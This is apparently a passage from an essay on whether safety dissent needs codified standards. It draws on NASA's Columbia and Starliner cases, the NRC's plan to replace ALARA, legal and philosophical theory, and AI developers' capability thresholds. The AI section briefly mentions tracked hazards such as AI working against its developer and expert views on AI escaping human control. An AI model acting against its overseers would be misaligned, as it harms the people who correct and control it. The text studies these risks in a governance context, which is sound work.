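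### Columbia: a clear rule that NASA kept breaking

The Columbia accident is a harder case for the view that a clear standard is enough. During launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam fell from the shuttle's external fuel tank and broke open a heat-resistant panel on the left wing. The shuttle came apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, NASA's specifications barred the critical zone of the shuttle's external tank from shedding any debris during launch, apart from the normal wearing away of its insulation by heat. They also required a shuttle design that would not shed debris dangerous to the crew or vehicle. The wing panels had to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, because designers had assumed that nothing substantial would hit them.

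There was little dispute about whether NASA had met its debris requirements. The board found that it had not met them on any mission, and that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable images. The foam that led to the loss of Columbia came from a ramp near the front of the tank, which had shed foam on at least six earlier flights.

NASA gradually came to accept these breaches. After early flights, engineers treated debris damage as a serious safety concern. But each shuttle came home and technicians repaired the tiles, so engineers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Managers began to class them as "in-family", meaning within previous experience, or as an accepted risk. In October 2002, foam from the ramp hit one of the shuttle Atlantis's boosters. Managers asked for an analysis of the cause but let the next shuttle fly before it was finished.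 They were treating the requirement as stricter than safety demanded because no strike had yet destroyed a shuttle. That was weak evidence, since nobody had shown what a large piece of foam would do to a wing panel.

The question came up again while Columbia was in orbit. Engineers analysing the debris strike used a model called Crater, which predicted how deeply debris would damage the shuttle's tiles. The model was based on tests with debris of about 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit Columbia was hundreds of times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. They wanted pictures of the wing from Defense Department satellites or telescopes. Managers asked whether anyone had a mandatory requirement for the pictures, found none, and dropped the request. The board noted that the engineers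 had to prove that the situation was unsafe, which reversed the normal burden of proof.

In July 2003, investigators fired a piece of foam of about the right size at a wing panel, and it punched a hole about 16 inches across. Once someone had built the equipment, an experiment could settle the dispute about what foam could do in an afternoon. The written requirement was clear, but it had made no difference because nobody with enough authority insisted on it. The independent technical authority that the board recommended could have stopped managers from violating the requirement, but it could also have granted a waiver if it had accepted the same reasoning about past flights.

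### Starliner: a number without a model

NASA faced a similar argument in 2024, during the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and Boeing and NASA engineers disagreed for weeks about whether the two astronauts could safely return in it. NASA required the chance of losing a crew to be no more than 1 in 270 per mission. Even with this precise limit, the engineers could not reliably calculate the risk, because they had no accepted model of how the damaged thrusters would behave.

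NASA decided the uncertainty was too great and brought the capsule back empty that September. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Unlike in the Challenger decision, doubt about the hardware counted against using it. Starliner landed safely, but one landing cannot show whether the risk to a crew would have been above or below 1 in 270.

In February 2026, NASA published an investigation of the flight and classed it as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, criticised the decision-making as well as the hardware. He wrote that disagreements about how to bring the crew home had deteriorated into unprofessional conduct. By then, NASA had had a formal dissent process for about two decades. People can reach a cautious decision without an agreed model, but in this case the process seems to have been unpleasant.

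### The NRC rewrites its radiation rules

In July 2026, the NRC proposed replacing ALARA, one of its best-known open-textured standards, with numerical thresholds. The proposal has led to an ongoing dispute over whether the standard that NRC staff would normally use to decide a case is adequate.

Radiation workers in the United States may receive up to 5 rem a year, and members of the public up to 0.1 rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for the harm it does, and a whole-body CT scan gives about one. Below these limits, the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle requires further reductions where reasonable. It follows from the linear no-threshold model (LNT), under which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is free of risk. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both ALARA and LNT. According to Zhang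 (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, the order said they lacked a "sound scientific basis".

The proposal would remove ALARA from the regulations and substitute what the NRC calls a graded approach to dose management, in which a plant has to do more as doses rise towards the limit. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, list the thresholds for workers:

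| Expected dose in a year | What the employer must or may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.1 rem | Must train the worker in radiation safety |
| Above 0.5 rem | Must monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Above 5 rem | May use a new extension, up to 10 rem in one year and 25 rem over five years |

The duties to train and monitor already exist, so the main change for ordinary work is the end of the general duty to keep reducing doses below the limit. Plants could use a cost test instead. The NRC's example figure is $5,200 per person-rem avoided, where a person-rem is one rem received by one person. A $60,000 shield that would spare a plant's workers 12 person-rem in total costs $5,000 per person-rem and passes the test. If it would spare them only 10, it costs $6,000 per person-rem, and the plant could justify leaving it out. This makes "reasonable" much easier to check, although a dissenter could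 still dispute the dose estimate or the dollar figure.

### Why the NRC wants a number

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the change with almost the same example that Kaplow had used. In an interview quoted in Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), he said that a driver facing a 55-mile limit would be confused by a second rule to drive "as slow as reasonably achievable". Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, agreed that the rules should have a number, because "'reasonable' is too loosey-goosey". Nieh thought that existing plants would notice little difference and that the change would mainly benefit designers of new reactors, who have to decide how much shielding to include. In the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*,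 he described these designers as trying to hit "a moving target".

In the proposed rule, the NRC says that people have come to read ALARA as a demand to use any available means of reducing doses, "without a reasonable stopping point". It also thinks the principle invites selective or inconsistent enforcement. As evidence, it says that the amount plant operators are willing to spend to avoid a given dose varies widely and is generally well above the agency's own benchmark.

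Kaplow's cost argument gives this some support. Radiation work is routine, so a threshold the NRC writes once can settle very many cases. But the same regulations cover reactors, hospitals and laboratories, and a standard that leaves room for judgment adapts more easily to such different places.

In 2021, the NRC denied three petitions to abandon LNT and ALARA, explaining that employers had to take reasonable measures, not every possible one. It now says that this description is still correct but that practice has drifted from it. It considered only clarifying the principle but concluded that the clarification would not last.

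### What the NRC found about the science

Despite the president's criticism, the NRC kept the LNT model. It acknowledged that cells can repair some radiation damage and that the effects of very low doses are hard to measure, but found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) had reported, citing anonymous sources, that an earlier draft would also have removed the model.

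The NRC also considered a purely "go/no-go" system, in which a plant would only have to show that doses were below a limit. That would work for cancer only if there were a dose below which radiation does not cause it, and the agency found no scientific consensus that one exists. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it based the 5-rem limit on a comparison with other industries, rather than on a point where danger begins. The limit made a radiation worker's risk of dying from a resulting cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in those industries. Measuring a dose is a technical matter, but choosing other industries as the benchmark was a judgement about how much risk workers should accept. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that favours nuclear power, makes the same point about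 dose limits in general.

Regulators can codify a standard while the science of a hazard is unsettled, which bears on the claim that AI safety has no standard because experts disagree about the hazards. In 1991, the NRC said it was "not firmly established" whether very low doses of radiation cause cancer. It adopted LNT anyway, as a policy, and wrote numerical limits that inspectors have enforced ever since. However, regulators could extrapolate from good evidence about high doses, including data from atomic bomb survivors.

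### The critics' reply

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) accepts the NRC's finding on LNT but rejects its conclusion. The group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) argues that keeping the model while dropping ALARA would make protection less cautious. If risk rises with every dose, a worker who receives 4 rem is in more danger than one who receives 1, although both are under the limit. The NRC answers that some reductions are too small to be worth their cost. Edwin Lyman, the UCS director of nuclear power safety, thinks ALARA already allows for that. He told McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, that the NRC should improve the principle, which some people wrongly take to require the lowest possible exposure at any cost.

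Both sides accept the LNT model of the hazard and agree that ALARA was always supposed to involve trade-offs, so they are closer than the public argument suggests. They disagree about whether the NRC can correct the misreading of ALARA without abolishing the principle, and about what employers will do once it is gone. Accepting LNT does not settle either question. Agreement about a hazard may therefore do less to resolve a dissent than the argument about AI assumes.

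The main international body in radiation protection recommends that workers receive an average of no more than 2 rem a year. The NRC had declined to match this, partly because American workers were already receiving less. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, speaking for herself, noted that average doses had stayed well below the NRC's higher limit with ALARA in place. She said the United States might need to align with other countries if ALARA is dropped. The numerical limit may have been adequate only because ALARA, which leaves room for judgment, applied as well. The NRC and the nuclear industry expect doses to stay low without it, since work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

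Other specialists gave mixed verdicts in Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, favoured a graded approach but wanted individual monitoring to start at 0.1 rem instead of 0.5. She thought some of the changes might be "just a different type of subjectivity". Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University thought the NRC's response was broadly consistent with the science, but called the industry's expected savings of $9.53 million a year "quite small". The America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026) pushed in the other direction, asking the agency to look again at LNT and the limits themselves.

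Martinez's objection is fair. Employers and inspectors now exercise their judgement repeatedly, whereas the NRC would exercise its judgement once, when it chose 0.5 rem and $5,200. Anyone contesting a decision under the new rules could check compliance more easily. But a worker who thought a permitted dose was needlessly high could no longer cite the regulatory phrase that now supports her.

### Hazards the limits leave out

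The standard does not account for health risks from radiation other than cancer. Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that someone at the 10 August meeting on the proposal asked why the NRC had not considered those risks. Mike Franovich, who directs the agency's research office, replied that there was no peer-reviewed consensus model that it could adopt in the time available. His answer may be reasonable for a regulator with a deadline, but it means that a dissenter worried about those risks would have no limit to cite, and that the lack of an accepted model would count against her.

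The lens of the eye is a similar case. The NRC has treated cataracts as an effect that appears only above a certain dose. Some research now suggests that they may occur at lower doses, or at random like cancer. The national radiation council has recommended cutting the annual limit for the lens from 15 rem to 5. The NRC calls the findings preliminary and has kept the limit, but it proposes to remove cataracts as an example from its definition of effects with a threshold.

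The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, is partly responsible for spotting such gaps in new reactor designs. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC announced a rule in November 2026 narrowing the committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues. In principle, this directs the committee towards the questions that existing standards handle worst. But someone has to decide which issues are novel before the committee sees them, and a dangerous flaw can be in a familiar design. Challenger's joints might not have seemed novel, since the design had already flown 24 times.

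### The request for the dissents

NRC staff who disagree with the overhaul can file a non-concurrence or a DPO. On 18 September, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, sent a letter requesting every dissent of either kind related to the president's order, along with management's responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The overhaul covers 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, so radiation protection is only one part of it.

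They also asked what criteria the NRC was using to decide that new requirements protect people at least as well as the old ones, and what results would lead it to restore a requirement it had removed. A panel would face the same questions if an employee filed a dissent against the new radiation rule. Because the panel could not use the rule to judge itself, it would have to fall back on "adequate protection", which the NRC has already stated its dose limits provide.

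Kaptur and Murray gave the agency 15 days to reply. It does not appear to have published a reply, so it is not publicly known whether any employee has dissented or how managers answered. The NRC (2026) wrote to Murray on 21 August, but about her earlier request for more time for public comment, which it refused. The rule could take effect early in 2027.

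## Whether a reasoned decision requires a standard fixed in advance

The second premise of the argument against formal dissent in AI is that a reasoned decision needs a standard, fixed beforehand, that both sides accept. This premise combines three claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. The decision needs some criterion. Whoever decides must be able to say what would make the dissenter right.
2. Both sides must have accepted that criterion before the dispute began.
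3. The criterion must be codified, as a written technical requirement.

A decision needs a criterion, but that does not mean it needs a codified standard. Engineers can share a criterion that is not written down, and a panel can apply one that the losing side never accepted.

### Fuller: an argument needs a principle

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) tried to work out what adjudication requires from the way people take part in it. He pointed out that people take part in an election by voting, and nobody has to defend the result as rational. In adjudication they present evidence and reasoned arguments, so the whole proceeding "becomes a farce" if the judge makes no attempt to decide rationally.

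An argument has to appeal to a principle or standard by which others can test it. Someone who says "I have a right to it" implies that such a standard exists, whereas someone who says "Give me that!" may just be begging or making a threat. Similarly, a dissenting engineer needs no principle to ask her managers to shut down a pressure vessel as a favour, but if she tells them it is unsafe, they can ask what she means by unsafe and how anyone could tell.

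This is a good argument that a decision needs a criterion, but it does not show that anyone must have written the criterion down or that both sides must have accepted it in advance.

Fuller also thought that some problems, which he called polycentric, do not suit adjudication. He compared them to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in the others. His first example was a collection of paintings that Mrs Timken left to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that got the Renoir might want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the two sides could not usefully argue about one painting at a time.

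Safety decisions can have the same structure. Fuller imagined a court finding a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings were no different, the ruling would imply that they all needed underpasses. Building them all might kill more people, through accidents such as those from blasting, than would die at crossings with only a warning sign. The court would not notice this, because it would hear only from the railway and one injured person.

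The railway example gives some support to codification, although Fuller did not use it that way. People who write a safety code can consider every crossing at once, while a panel hearing a single dissent may miss the effects of its ruling elsewhere. Fuller thought only contracts and direction by managers were suitable for solving highly polycentric problems. NASA's dissent process is already close to direction by managers, because it sends disputes up the management chain. Fuller also stressed that almost every case is polycentric to some degree, so the question is when a problem becomes too polycentric for a panel to decide.

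### Courts that decline to decide

US federal courts sometimes refuse to decide a case because they lack a workable standard. In Baker v. Carr (1962), the Supreme Court listed the signs that a dispute belongs to the elected branches instead of the courts, including "a lack of judicially discoverable and manageable standards for resolving it". This supports the second premise, since even professional judges are unwilling to rule on some questions without a standard.

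The Court refused on these grounds in Rucho v. Common Cause (2019), a case about partisan gerrymandering, or drawing electoral districts to favour one party. North Carolina's Republican legislators had told their mapmaker to aim for ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones. In a companion case from Maryland, Democrats needed to remove only about 10,000 people from a district to equalise populations, but they moved roughly 360,000 out and 350,000 in.

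In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts agreed that the district maps were "highly partisan, by any measure". But legislators may lawfully give some weight to party interests, and he found nothing in the Constitution that answered "How much is too much?" The dissenting justices suggested comparing each map with all those the state's own criteria would allow, and measuring how far it was from the middle one. Roberts asked whether the limit should be 20, 40 or 60 per cent away from the middle, and why. He also objected to judging the mapmakers by criteria they had chosen themselves.

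However, the Court decided Baker without a precise standard. Tennessee was still using electoral districts based on a 60-year-old census, so votes in districts that had grown counted for less. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that judges had no clear way to tell good representation from bad. vLex's *Baker v. Carr* calls this the "standards problem." The majority thought general principles of equal protection were enough to start with. Two years later, the Court ruled that one person's vote in a congressional election should be worth as much as another's. Lower courts could apply that rule with simple arithmetic. For example, a state with 9 million people and 10 districts should have about 900,000 people in each.

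Starting without a standard is risky, and with partisan gerrymandering it failed. In 1986 a majority of the justices agreed that courts could hear such claims but could not agree on a test, and the Court was still divided in 2004.

Richard Fallon's *Judicially Manageable Standards and Constitutional Meaning* (2006) argued that Baker is closer to the normal pattern. Some constitutional provisions are precise enough to apply directly, such as the rule that a president must be at least 35. Most are not, so judges devise tests for applying them. Manageable standards are therefore "far more often the products or outputs" of constitutional cases than something judges start with. Fallon added that the Court weighs costs and benefits so loosely when deciding whether a standard is manageable that its own method would not qualify as manageable.

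Rucho also depended on the limited authority of federal judges. Roberts noted that Florida's supreme court had struck down a gerrymandered map in 2015 because Florida's constitution bars maps drawn "with the intent to favor or disfavor a political party". That wording does not specify how much partisanship is too much either, but it gave Florida's judges a legal basis for ruling on the question. An executive who hears a dissent at the NRC or NASA already has the authority to rule on it.

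Declining a case also has different consequences inside an organisation than in a court. Roberts could leave gerrymandering to Congress and the states, but if a dissent panel declines to rule on whether a reactor may keep running, the reactor keeps running and the panel has in effect decided for the managers.

### What kind of procedure a dissent panel is

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice, which Mandle and Reidy (2014), in *Procedural justice*, summarise with his examples.

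| Kind | Is there a right outcome independent of the procedure? | Does the procedure guarantee it? | Rawls's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | Two people share a cake: one cuts and the other chooses |
| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | A fair procedure makes any outcome just | A lottery |

A precise written standard can make the procedure for settling a technical dispute nearly perfect, because a panel that only has to measure a vessel's wall will almost certainly get the right answer.

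When measurement is not enough, a dissent panel is more like a criminal trial. The vessel will either hold or burst whatever the panel decides, just as the defendant either did or did not commit the crime. Courts have no procedure that guarantees the right verdict, but they can still have good reasons for their decisions. So one wrong decision does not show that a panel's procedure was bad.

A defender of codification could reply that a criminal court at least has a written definition of the crime. This reply is strongest for disputes about acceptable risk, because engineers may be able to estimate the chance of losing a crew but cannot determine by experiment whether 1 in 270 is low enough. When a panel decides such a question, a fair process is probably not enough to make the result right, as it would be under pure procedure. If it were enough, the panel could toss a coin. Astronauts would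 reasonably object, since there are better and worse reasons for accepting a risk, such as how much the mission matters and whether there is a safer way home. A panel can weigh those reasons without a numerical limit fixed in advance, but it should acknowledge that its ruling depends partly on judgement.

### Questions that science cannot answer

In 1972 the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described problems that may never have an agreed technical answer. In *Science and Trans-Science*, he called questions "trans-scientific" if people can ask them of science but science cannot answer them.

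His best-known example was the effect of low doses of radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays, or roughly 30 rem, doubled the rate of mutation. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 0.15 rem should raise the rate by 0.15/30, or half a per cent. Detecting this increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million even at 60 per cent. The question mattered because standard-setting bodies at the time considered a yearly dose of about 0.17 rem acceptable for groups of the public.

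Slight or rare hazards are harder to measure, so standards based on direct evidence may be missing where people most want them. Regulators can still codify a limit, as the NRC did for radiation doses, but a dissenter can then fairly say that the limit rests on a policy choice as well as on evidence.

A reply in the journal Minerva, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, suggested separating questions that science could never answer from those it cannot answer yet. A dissent panel would need to make the same distinction. An experiment requiring 8 billion mice is impractical, but NASA could have tested how a foam strike affects a shuttle wing before Columbia's final flight. In a case like Columbia's, ordering the test may be the most useful ruling the panel can make.

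Weinberg thought people should still adjudicate questions that science cannot answer. He wanted scientists to settle the scientific questions and politicians to settle conflicts of values. For the trans-scientific questions, he thought formal hearings, with opposing experts and cross-examination, seemed the best option. His model was the reactor licensing board, which had to find "reasonable assurance" that the public would be safe, an open-textured standard. He hoped cross-examination would make experts admit where their knowledge ended. In the dispute over low-level radiation, neither side had been quite willing to call the question unresolvable.

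Harold Green, a professor whom Weinberg cites, objected that members of the public at these hearings usually knew less than the company applying for the licence. Dissenting employees are often better informed, since they may know the system as well as their managers do.

### The experimenters' regress

Weinberg assumed that scientists can at least settle scientific questions by experiment. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that this can be difficult when scientists disagree about whether the phenomenon exists. His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. Weber's detector was a large aluminium bar that was supposed to vibrate as a wave passed. He reported about seven signals a day, far more than theory seemed to allow.

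Other groups built six detectors and found nothing. Feiten reports in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a seminar handout on Collins's work, that Weber criticised all six experiments and that his critics found fault with five. To know who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. A working detector would give the correct result, but they disagreed about what that was. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. Some of the scientists he interviewed judged the experiments by the experimenter's reputation, the prestige of the university or even nationality.

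If Collins is right, agreeing on whether someone ran a safety test properly may be harder than it looks. Suppose an AI developer tests a model for a dangerous ability and finds none, but a dissenter thinks the ability exists and the testers failed to draw it out. The two sides would then disagree about the quality of the test because they disagree about the hazard. A written testing procedure would help only if both trusted it to find the ability.

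Calibration is one way to resolve such a dispute. Weber's critics sent known electrical pulses into their bars to see how well the detectors picked them up. They eventually persuaded Weber to do the same, and the results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins thought Weber weakened his case by agreeing, since Weber could have argued that a pulse at one end of a bar is unlike a wave passing through all of it.

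The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin thought Collins was too pessimistic. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) explains that Franklin saw calibration as a reasonable way to validate results independently of how people interpret them. Franklin also argued in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that Weber's experiment was "not at all typical" of physics. Feiten adds that scientists' use of reputation as a guide does not prove that they had nothing better. These are good objections to treating the regress as a general feature of science, but they are less reassuring about a new hazard, where nobody may have a known signal to calibrate the test with.

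### Building standards from cases

Common-law courts have always decided some disputes without a code. Judges developed much of the law of negligence by comparing each new case with earlier ones. Fuller thought this also helped courts cope with polycentric problems, because they could revise a principle when later cases revealed unforeseen effects. Judges still need to compare cases when there is a code. Dorf's *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design* (2003) starts from the fact that legal rules often fail to give a definite answer in a concrete dispute.

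Deciding case by case can be unfair to the first people affected. In Chenery II (1947), the Supreme Court let a federal agency announce a new principle and apply it to a company's managers in the same case. *Court Should Reexamine Chenery II* (2023) argues that courts should enforce limits on this power to protect people from ad hoc decisions, and points out that only four justices signed the opinion. The objection has less force for internal dissent, where the usual question is what to do next and nobody should be punished for losing. It still has some force for people such as the reactor owners in the sump case, who had to act before they knew the test.

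A dissent process may also take a long time to build up useful precedents. The NRC, for example, receives only a few DPOs a year, on many different subjects. Precedent works only if later decision-makers follow it or explain why they have not. At Palo Verde, the extension stood even though the panel could not distinguish it from one the NRC had refused. An organisation that wants its past rulings to serve as standards has to give them more weight than that earlier refusal received.

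### Ending a dispute without agreement

Scientific disputes often end without a rule fixed beforehand. Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 nobody else believed Weber had seen gravitational waves, although Weber never changed his mind before he died in 2000. His field reached a conclusion without his consent. Courts also routinely decide cases without the defendant's agreement, since a defendant can think a law unjust and still receive a reasoned verdict under it.

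The dispute over Weber's claims is poor evidence that such disputes end for the right reasons. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, credits its end partly to certain scientists' determined efforts to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. One critic's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no detection "would have just sunk without trace", so they published a more forceful one. The dispute also took about six years, and few managers could wait that long. A dissent panel that relied on scientists' reputations would be faster, but it would decide partly on rank, which the process is supposed to prevent.

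Agreement can also develop during the argument. Fuller believed that people can understand their own aims better by working them out together. In a reply to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, he took Nagel to think that this was possible only in a group that already shared moral values. Even if that is true, many engineering disputes would meet this condition, because neither the dissenter nor her managers want the vessel to burst. Agreement would be harder to reach if they differed over how much risk other people should bear.

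### Dissent that needs no verdict

A dissent process can also be useful without deciding who is right. It can warn leaders about a risk, or leave a record for someone to consult when new evidence appears. In the NRC's 2018 review, participants largely agreed that recording a differing view and answering it was worthwhile in itself.

Weinberg saw a similar benefit in public debate about nuclear power. Americans argued openly about reactor safety, while little such debate could be heard in the Soviet Union. American reactors had more safety systems, and until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised water reactors had no containment shells. He thought public participation might partly explain the difference, even though the public could not settle the technical questions. But he also thought public discussion had the drawback of making unlikely accidents seem more plausible.

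The second premise concerns reasoned decisions, so it does not apply to channels that only inform or record. Such channels do not show that a resolution channel can do without a criterion.

### When the criterion has to be in place

Only the claim that a decision needs some criterion is fully correct. Suppose the engineer fears that hydrogen is making the steel of her vessel brittle, and no code covers the problem. A panel could decide that the vessel may run only if inspectors could find a crack before it grew dangerously deep. Nobody had written that test down, and neither side had accepted it before the dispute. But the engineer can argue that it is too lax, her managers can present evidence that they meet it, and an outsider can check whether the ruling follows from it.

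A panel that sets its test late could choose one that defeats the dissenter. It can largely prevent this by announcing the test before the inspection results come in, even if the dispute began months earlier. A code offers stronger protection because its drafters usually don't know whose case it will decide, while a panel facing a production deadline may be tempted to invent a convenient test. That is a good reason to use a code where an adequate one exists, but a panel can still reach a reasoned decision without one.

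## What frontier AI developers have to judge a safety dispute against

The fourth premise is that AI safety has no agreed standard because experts disagree about the hazards themselves. They do disagree, but about several different things, and a written rule can help with some of them more than others. Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model, and one of its researchers thinks the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. She and her managers might disagree about any of five questions:

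1. Whether the hazard exists. Her managers may think the hard part is laboratory skill, which no chatbot can supply.
2. How likely the harm is. They may agree that the model could help, but not on the chance that someone will use it to kill people.
3. Whether a test measures the hazard. The model may have done badly in a virology quiz, and she may think a quiz reveals little about practical help.
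4. Whether the model has met a threshold. The company's policy may require more safeguards once a model can "significantly help" an amateur, and they may disagree about what is significant.
5. What risk is acceptable. Even if they agree on everything else, they may disagree about whether the model's benefits justify the danger.

The question about a threshold arises only because AI developers have written down capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires further safeguards.

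### How far experts differ

Surveys show wide disagreement about whether AI could cause a catastrophe and how likely that is. For *Why do experts disagree on existential risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Still, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts also knew least about the main safety arguments, so some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. Unfamiliarity should matter less among safety staff at an AI company.

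An older and larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), asked 2,778 researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found broad agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control. Opinions on whether that might change within several years ranged from implausible to likely.

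AI companies also differ over which hazards need a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve developers' policies as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table uses METR's entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
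|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates or speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that works against its developer's intentions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation of people | No | No | Yes |

A company that leaves a hazard out of its safety policy may think the hazard is real, but consider the harm too small for this kind of policy or deal with it elsewhere. Others can still dispute that choice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its models, Mowshowitz called it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats. He understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the company had to deal with them in practice.

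Experts also disagree about what the tests show. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR concluded that the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, so a dissenter could accept every test score and still reject the conclusion.

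METR's best-known measure tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes it because 66 of the 170 tasks were single steps that take a person 30 seconds or less, and only seven were AI research tasks of eight hours or more. The 2026 edition of the international report describes a more general "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice.

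There is less systematic evidence about how much risk experts would accept. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced models, as NPR reported. The signatures show that many insiders thought the pace too dangerous, but not how much risk they would have accepted.

### What the companies have written down

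The three companies' thresholds for biological weapons are similar but not interchangeable:

- Anthropic's covers AI that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
- OpenAI's "High" threshold covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
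- Google DeepMind's covers help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

These standards are open to interpretation, but they are more useful than "adequate protection". Each specifies who gets the help and what they might do with it, and two also specify what to compare the model with. A company could use them to design an experiment, for example by giving one group of novices the model and another group older tools, then counting how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. If 30 per cent succeed with the model and 20 per cent without it, both sides can accept the figures, but the thresholds do not specify whether an increase of ten percentage points is "significant" or "meaningful".

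METR notes that two developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical thresholds. A minimum score on a named test would settle whether a model has met the threshold almost as well as a gauge settles whether a wall is thick enough. The dispute would then be about whether the test measures the hazard. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while understanding of AI risk is still "nascent and evolving".

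Anthropic has moved away from precise rules. Its first policy, in 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic began to require an argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. It also dropped a sixfold safety margin between current models and the threshold, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise margin. The current policy calls for "a strong argument" that risks are low, which is close to a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

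Anthropic can also withdraw a commitment. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, Semafor reported. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". An employee who wants a pause can no longer cite that pledge, and can cite the rewritten policy only in narrow cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor and lacks a strong argument that the risk is contained.

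The policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks, but it has no equivalent of NASA's limit of a 1 in 270 chance of losing a crew. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if a major part of the argument is that competitors' models make the extra risk small.

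### Laws, codes and technical standards

California's SB 53 gives these company policies some legal force. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets and assesses its thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but it leaves the thresholds to the developer. The developer can change them as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A dissenter can use the law to hold her employer to its own rules, but not to show that those rules are too weak.

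The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about the form a threshold must take. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign must define tiers for each serious risk, based on what the model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The measurability requirement would give a dissenter grounds to object to a threshold that nobody can measure. But the code lets the company decide where each tier begins.

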